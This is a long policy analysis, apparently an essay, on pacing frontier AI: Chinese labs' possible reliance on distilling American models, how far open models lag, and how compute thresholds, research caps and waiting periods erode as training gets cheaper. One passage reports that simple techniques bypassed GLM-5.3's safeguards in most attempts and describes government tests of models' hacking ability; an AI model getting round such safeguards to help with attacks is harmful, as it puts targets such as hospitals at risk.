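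Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, it got a little over a billion, less than a third of the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. The exchanges could therefore explain much about MiniMax's models but probably far less about DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek's cheap run started the argument. DeepSeek may also have learned from other companies' models, or from exchanges that Anthropic didn't detect.

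Heavy use of Claude doesn't seem to predict which Chinese lab does best. When Interconnects ranked labs by their best public models in July, Moonshot came third and Zhipu, which Anthropic hadn't accused in February, came fifth. MiniMax wasn't in the top eight.

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusation within a long debate about where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models. The question for pacing is how much the accused labs gained from it, although whether they had permission matters legally. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't examine its records, though it says other companies confirmed some of its findings.

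Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to that model. A lab that switches so quickly must expect to gain something from each new release, and it would lose that gain if the releases stopped.

### What followers do for themselves

DeepSeek has inventions of its own. To predict the next token, a model normally uses its record of all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute and memory for long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to compress that record and, in some parts of the model, use only the most relevant pieces. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a record one tenth the size. Epoch AI also credits DeepSeek with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1.

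DeepSeek publishes these methods, so leaders that slowed down would still get ideas from China while sending fewer back. This would help the leaders catch up again later.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to copy. According to Epoch AI, Lambert argues that a model usually learns to reason across many kinds of task through its own trial and error, so a follower still has to build practice environments for its model and pay for the training. Moonshot did this for K3 with its millions of sandboxes, and could continue while American labs waited.

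Lambert, who supports open models, argues in Interconnects that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He was convinced mainly by K3's quality and by meeting Moonshot's staff, not by any record of Moonshot's training data. He also thinks Chinese labs spend less partly because they concentrate on catching up, which is cheaper than inventing the next approach. If so, followers depend on leaders even when they copy nothing, and would face higher costs once they had no one left to catch up with.

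Leaders may be gaining an advantage that followers can't easily copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users. The leaders would keep collecting that feedback under proposals that shift compute from research to serving customers.

### How far behind the followers are

A follower's capability lag is the time between the release of the first leading model that was as good as the follower's and the release of the follower's model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the day a model's weights became public as its release date and compares scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a different Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI averages the lag over time on its own index of general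 capability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR data to compare the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

Governments run their own tests. CAISI (2026), an American government centre that evaluates AI models, tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests how well models can break into computers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also measures hacking ability, using an Epoch AI index.

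| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro's reasoning, by DeepSeek's own estimate | 3 to 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | V4-Pro, general index | 2.2 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, nine benchmarks, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
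| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Clark | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi K3 did very well on general tests. Interconnects reported that it came second on one index and third on another, and estimated that the gap to the leading models had shrunk to three to five months, from the usual six to nine. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

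Kimi K3 did much worse than the best models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the two government institutes in which models tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

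The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That is plausible because the American labs' public models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would have few good examples to learn from.

A month later, Zhipu announced a model that seemed to have caught up. According to Zhipu, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. It also found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

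In outside tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leaders. GLM-5.3 may match the leading models at finding flaws but not at carrying out a whole attack.

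### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of the lag behind American models range from about two to eight months for V4-Pro alone. CAISI found that DeepSeek's published benchmarks put the model level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's own tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public test of fixing software, V4-Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Labs can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions may end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

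CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up, so its estimate deserves more weight than the company's. It treats models like students taking an exam:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are roughly 12 times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. That is a large difference for a gap of some months, and most of it would not show up on a test where both models score close to 100%.

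The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in November because 29 days passed without a better open model, so a lag measured on release day will look shorter than an average over the whole year. Raschka's 95 days for K3 run to the publication of its weights, which Moonshot had planned for 27 July, 11 days after it first offered the model online. Counting to the online launch instead would give about 84 days.

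Even a good index is imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2. Taken alone, that range would allow a lag of more than eight months or no lag. The errors are probably similar for all models, so the real uncertainty about the lag is smaller, but a one-month difference between two estimates of it means little.

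Tests also go out of date. Using tests from the period, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which was about seven months older. yaroslavvb's index matches V3 to an earlier model, which gives a lag of 9.8 months.

None of these measures includes what the leaders have built but not released, so the real lag between labs is probably longer. For pacing, the private tests are the better guide to how far ahead the leaders are, and they suggest more room to slow down than the headlines about K3 did. But a government worried about cyberattacks on hospitals should pay more attention to hacking tests than to any general average.

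### What the leaders could do with their lead

Suppose that a follower is g months behind and the leaders stop completely for T months. The follower can keep learning from models the leaders have already released, so it draws level after about g months whether or not it depends on them. After that, a dependent follower slows down. If d is the share of its speed that came from having leaders ahead of it, then at the end of the pause it is ahead by

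(T − g) × (1 − d) months of normal progress.

If a follower starts four months behind and the leaders pause for a year, an independent follower (d = 0) ends up eight months ahead. One that gets half its speed from the leaders ends up four months ahead, and a wholly dependent one (d = 1) only draws level. These figures are rough because in practice a follower would start running out of things to copy before it drew level.

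The followers' dependence on the leaders therefore protects the leaders from falling behind, but doesn't preserve their lead. This dependence matters little in a pause of less than four months, but a great deal in the year or two that Amodei hopes for. His rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead is right if the followers are independent. If the followers are wholly dependent, the leaders can wait much longer and still be at least level with them when they resume.

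If the leaders in this example slowed to half speed instead of stopping, they would stay ahead for eight months. After that, a follower that depended entirely on them would have to match their pace.

The leaders could also stop offering their newest models to the public, so followers would have to train on the outputs of older ones. But the leaders would lose revenue, and under most pacing proposals labs would serve more customers. Customers have to see a model's outputs to use it, and anyone who sees enough outputs can train on them.

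A government that mainly fears misuse has less reason to care whether followers depend on the leaders. Either way, a follower may publish a model as good as the leaders' within months of the pause, and its safeguards may be weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. But a pause that begins before the leaders reach a dangerous level would help much more if followers are dependent, because they would then probably take longer to reach that level on their own.

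### What would settle it

The closest thing to an experiment so far is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to trusted defenders, so other labs had little chance to train on its outputs. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues found that it was also good at building complete attacks.

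This suggests that a follower can reach a new capability within months without learning from the first model that had it. But Zhipu knew the capability was possible, and other strong American models were public by then. Anthropic was also judging a competitor, although CAISI agreed that GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking.

Anthropic's efforts to block distillation since February are a weaker test. If Chinese labs depended heavily on Claude and the blocking worked, they should have fallen further behind. By Raschka's measure, the best open models' lag instead narrowed from 95 days in July to 64 in early November. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much distillation the blocking prevented, and the labs could have switched to other American models.

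It seems most likely that followers depend partly on the leaders. The several-fold savings from distillation are too large to ignore, but it would be surprising if labs that could only copy had built K3 and GLM-5.3.

A real pause by all the leading labs would give a much better answer, if it lasted long enough. Followers that depend on the leaders would look the same as those that don't until they caught up, so the pause would have to be longer than the lag. Anthropic's six-week postponement is too short, and its American rivals haven't stopped. If the leaders released nothing stronger for a year, and the best Chinese models passed the leaders' level and kept improving at their old rate, the Chinese labs would clearly be independent. If their models clustered around that level instead, the labs probably needed the leaders.

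The tests would have to be private, because followers could tune their models to public tests and seem to overtake the leaders. Someone would also have to track how many chips the followers had, because a lab that ran short of chips during the pause would slow down even if it had never learned anything from the leaders.

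## Whether limits on computing power can hold as training gets cheaper

Most rules for the strongest AI models apply above some amount of training compute, so they gradually weaken as training becomes more efficient. Caps on training runs weaken the most, but a waiting period may slow labs more as progress speeds up.

### Why rules count training compute

A lab knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before starting it, because it has already chosen the number of parameters and tokens. A compute rule can therefore apply before the model exists. Tests of the finished model come later, when someone may already have stolen the weights.

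Inspectors can also check compute without reading a lab's code. The number of chips, their speed and the length of the run set an upper limit on the computation used. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in about 54 days. Even at their highest rated speed, those chips would have performed fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so an inspector could rule out a run of 10²⁶ from these figures alone. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that checking is also easier because only a few companies have so much computing power.

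Compute is an indirect measure of danger. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that the assumptions behind training thresholds may no longer hold, because labs now get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the worry that a threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) still calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to plan for changing the level at which a threshold is set, and for replacing compute with another measure if compute stops working.

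### Which thresholds would have covered V3

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). A federal draft bill from June 2026 closely follows the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

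Amodei has proposed a lower threshold. BestHub reports that his June 2026 plan would require outside testing of models above 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the lowest threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
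|---|---:|---|---|
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ | Mainly transparency duties | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties | Not covered |
| Amodei's June 2026 plan | 10²⁵ | Outside testing before release | Not covered |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Prohibited |
| Draft treaty | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Already prohibited |

Training DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the compute threshold in the American laws and a third of the European threshold, but more than three times the treaty's limit. DeepSeek couldn't have stayed under that limit by using less precise arithmetic, because the treaty counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation.

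The treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. If DeepSeek's chips ran at 15 to 35% of their rated speed, training R1 from V3 took roughly 0.8 to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. So the treaty might have stopped a lab from making R1 even if the lab had downloaded V3 for free.

The original text of New York's act partly addressed cheap training by also covering smaller models distilled from large ones. The legislature amended the act in March 2026, and IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the result as neatly aligned with California's law, which has no such clause. This suggests that the amendment removed the clause.

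The treaty is the only one of these rules that directly limits how large a model anyone may train. If its cap goes out of date, labs can legally build the models it was supposed to prevent, whereas an outdated transparency threshold means regulators learn less than they should.

### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose that a dangerous capability now takes C FLOP to train, that the threshold is T, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. The capability slips below the threshold after

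t = ln(C / T) / ln(g) years.

Estimates of g range from about 1.6 in controlled experiments to 60 for labs that are catching up.

| Compute needed now, relative to the threshold | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times | 4.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 7 months |
| 100 times | 9.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 14.7 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

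Each tenfold reduction in the starting threshold adds the same amount of time, about two years if efficiency triples annually but only seven months at the fastest rate. So a government can't make a threshold last for decades just by setting it low at the start.

The right value of g depends partly on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. The highest estimates are for labs matching a level another lab has already reached. If a cap begins early and every lab obeys it, nobody has a dangerous model to copy, so a lower rate is more plausible. If the leaders have already built one, the right-hand columns are a better guide.

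Nobody knows C either. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses and say they set them low because setting them too high could be disastrous. If they thought they had a hundredfold margin but had only a tenfold one, the threshold would last half as long as they expected.

Progress can also come in jumps, which would give governments less warning than steady progress. The Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A jump of that size would reduce a hundredfold margin to about fourteenfold. If efficiency then tripled annually, the margin would last 2.4 years instead of 4.2.

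### What it takes to keep lowering it

Regulators can preserve their margin by lowering the threshold each year by the same factor that training efficiency improves. With efficiency tripling every year, the treaty's ban threshold would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, reaching the level below which the treaty now requires no monitoring.

The limit on unsupervised clusters would have to fall too. The treaty would allow up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centres. If they ran at the same share of their rated speed as DeepSeek's chips did for V3, they would need 5.7 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes a prohibited run impractical for now. But if training a dangerous model came to require only 10²² operations, the same cluster could do it in three weeks.

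Cutting the allowance threefold each year would reduce it to a single H100 in about two and a half years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year and the allowance shrank to match, it would reach that level in about 14 months.

At first, inspectors would mostly visit large data centres. Later they would have to visit universities and small companies, and eventually check people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Some training may also move to smaller sites that nobody monitors.

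If governments stopped trusting the monitoring, they might switch off their AI chips and let rivals confirm that the power was off. Barnett calls this a last resort because it would end the income from existing models and make restraint much more expensive. He and his co-authors therefore want to restrict research as well as compute while control is still possible.

### Whether a cap would slow the efficiency gains

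A compute cap would last longer if it also made better training methods harder to find. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap might let a government slow algorithmic progress without policing ideas.

Barnett tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 had used. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments in the original paper and recorded how much hardware the researchers had. The examples below give that hardware in H100 equivalents.

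| Innovation | What it does | Compute for experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Byte-pair encoding | Cuts text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic design of nearly all language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the model stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.6 |
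| ZeRO | Saves memory when many chips train one model | Negligible | 51 |

V3's final run used about 80,000 times as much compute as the Transformer experiments. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers only had to check that these methods worked on enough chips.

Barnett then found that limiting researchers to eight H100s would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would limiting their total compute to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. This is evidence against Anthropic's argument that a shortage of chips will stop Chinese labs from finding clever algorithms.

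The figures leave out failed experiments, which can use far more compute than the successes. But even if the Transformer's inventors had used a hundred times as much compute on failures as on successes, V3's final run would still have used about 800 times their total. A more serious problem is that many papers test an idea only on small models. Someone must then find out whether it works on large ones, and Barnett often doesn't count that later work.

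Other limitations make caps look more effective than they would be. Researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner, and look for methods suited to the chips they had.

Counting innovations also doesn't show how much each one contributed to progress. Gundlach and colleagues studied progress up to 2023 and attributed most of the gains they could account for to two changes, one of which was the Transformer. The Transformer was also one of the cheaper innovations in the catalogue, so a cap that stopped half of the innovations could have stopped much less than half of the progress.

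The compute needed for experiments is rising, though. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow research. Barnett studied only pretraining in open models, so the results could be quite different for closed labs and newer work on reinforcement learning.

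Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives compute a larger role. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Here, cutting research compute tenfold while keeping the same researchers would slow progress to about 35% of its previous speed. If efficiency would otherwise have tripled every year, a threshold with a hundredfold margin would last about 12 years instead of four. This assumes that everyone who makes useful discoveries obeys the cap.

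Barnett's and Tadepalli's results are compatible. A researcher with eight H100s might eventually find a given method, but can't test as many candidates each month as someone with 8,000. A cap can therefore slow research considerably even if it permanently prevents few discoveries.

Compute may also matter more as AI takes over research, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on too. If AI did all the labour in Tadepalli's formula, and the cap covered the chips it ran on, a tenfold cut in compute would make progress ten times slower.

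### Caps on training runs and on research

Cheaper training weakens a cap on the size of training runs more than it weakens any other form of pacing. The calculation above applies directly to such a cap, and the cap leaves labs free to use the rest of their chips to look for the efficiency gains that will defeat it. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity is less vulnerable, because a model that predicts text too well breaks the rule however little it cost to train. But better post-training could still make a model more dangerous without lowering its perplexity.

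New methods can also accumulate unused. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this concern about the *AI 2040* plan, in which companies publish their algorithms and an international body bans those it considers too dangerous. A country that left the agreement could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. A training cap with no limit on research has a similar problem, because labs could keep finding methods that a cheater could then use in a larger run.

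A cap on research compute, which Tadepalli favours, holds up better because it slows the search for cheaper ways to train models. The evaluator METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after allowing for the fact that a company has good reason to buy more chips for experiments when its researchers work faster. On that estimate, more of the speedup comes from chips, which a regulator can count.

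Larsen and Dean would cap research as a percentage of each lab's compute. Their example lab starts with 64% of its chips on capabilities research. If it had to cut that share to 15% but its total stock of chips grew fourfold a year, it would have as many chips for research as before in just over 12 months. That fits their estimate that the cap would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The lab would also get more from each chip if efficiency kept improving.

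Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a limit that wouldn't grow with the lab. His options include holding research spending to 10% of what a company spends on compute at the end of 2026 and cutting it to zero. A fixed limit would last longer, but labs would resist it more as their unused capacity grew.

Larsen and Dean also explain how auditors might enforce a cap. A lab would log every job, including who ran it, which chips it used and for how long. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check them.

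Larsen and Dean think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if labs tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, a lab limited to using 15% for research could secretly use 21%. By Tadepalli's formula, its research would then be about 16% faster than it should be, which wouldn't ruin the slowdown. A lab that no auditor can enter is a harder problem. An American research cap wouldn't restrict a cheap foreign lab, though that lab would eventually have fewer new American ideas to copy.

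### How much a waiting period delays

A waiting period doesn't depend on how much a model cost to train. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which operators use to limit the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the waiting period's effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

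| Wait | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
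| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delay grows with each milestone because the lab loses a little speed at every step. But it remains short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a lab's models improve by the equivalent of 50% more compute in 60 days, but only 10% more in 14 days.

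Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait wouldn't gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If the delay rose in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of about six months. Westover suggests a wait of that length as a temporary measure. Since both sets of estimates come from the same model, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about Anthropic's 14 days. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, so even if every day of waiting delayed development by a full day, the six waits would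 add up to only 84 days.

Faster efficiency gains make a waiting period more effective because it holds researchers further back. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year and chips fourfold, a 60-day-old model would be behind by a factor of 2.5 in effective compute instead of 1.5. A compute threshold, however, would fail sooner then.

Cheap training creates a different loophole. Suppose an American lab has to wait nine months before using its own new model, but a Chinese lab publishes one only four months behind the American frontier. The American lab's researchers could download and use the Chinese model instead. A long wait therefore has to cover every model, whoever trained it. The AI Futures Project's version does this by allowing only AIs that finished training at least nine months earlier.

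In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean, who post as elifland and romeo (2026), judge research caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. Caps slow labs immediately, while waiting periods have more effect later, when AI contributes more to research. If they could get only one, they would accept whichever is politically easier.

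### Whether to block unsafe models instead

A rule that blocks models without adequate safeguards depends on what a model can do, so it doesn't go out of date as training gets cheaper, but the models it covers become harder to find. Regulators can't assess every model, and if they use compute to choose which ones to assess, they again rely on a threshold that cheaper training can make outdated. Under Amodei's June plan, a company could train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and never face the required tests. Regulators could instead test any model that scores well on public benchmarks, but the tests would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

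Amodei wants governments to be able to block internal training and use as well as public releases, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. He believes the danger depends heavily on how companies build AI, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. On that view, it makes sense to stop a careless lab and let a careful one continue. A research cap slows both equally and also delays the benefits of AI.

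Westover thinks this approach would come too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as expected. A company that slows down now also shows rivals that it is serious, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe.

He also points out that someone might steal a lab's discoveries, which makes them dangerous even if the lab never releases a dangerous model. Cheap training matters most to the argument here, because if a lab finds a way to train a dangerous model for $5 million, blocking the lab's own model doesn't stop a thief who can afford to use the method. A research cap might delay the discovery itself.

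Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to show that a model strong enough to be dangerous is safe, so a flawed assessment could give a dangerous model official approval. Companies might also avoid difficult tests if a poor result could stop their work. He also worries that regulators could block a model for so long that an adversary gets ahead, though this applies at least as much to his own suggestion of cutting research compute to zero.

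I find the argument about timing fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that a fixed cap is at the right level. An auditor can check whether a lab used 15% of its compute for research, but not whether 15% is safe. In August the AI Futures Project itself warned that most of the delay from a constant percentage comes while models are still relatively weak. A good system of safety assessments would save more of the slowdown for later, when the risks are higher and stronger AI can help with safety research. Lifland also wants governments to be able to block models, despite the difficult judgments involved, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks.

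The Institute for Progress proposes a middle course, in which governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company's AI began doing that research, the company would have an incentive to move chips and staff into serving customers, building applications or making AI research safer. Cheaper training wouldn't make such a rule obsolete, because the rule depends on what a lab's AI is doing, not on how much compute was used to train it. But regulators would need to see inside the lab to know when the rule applied.
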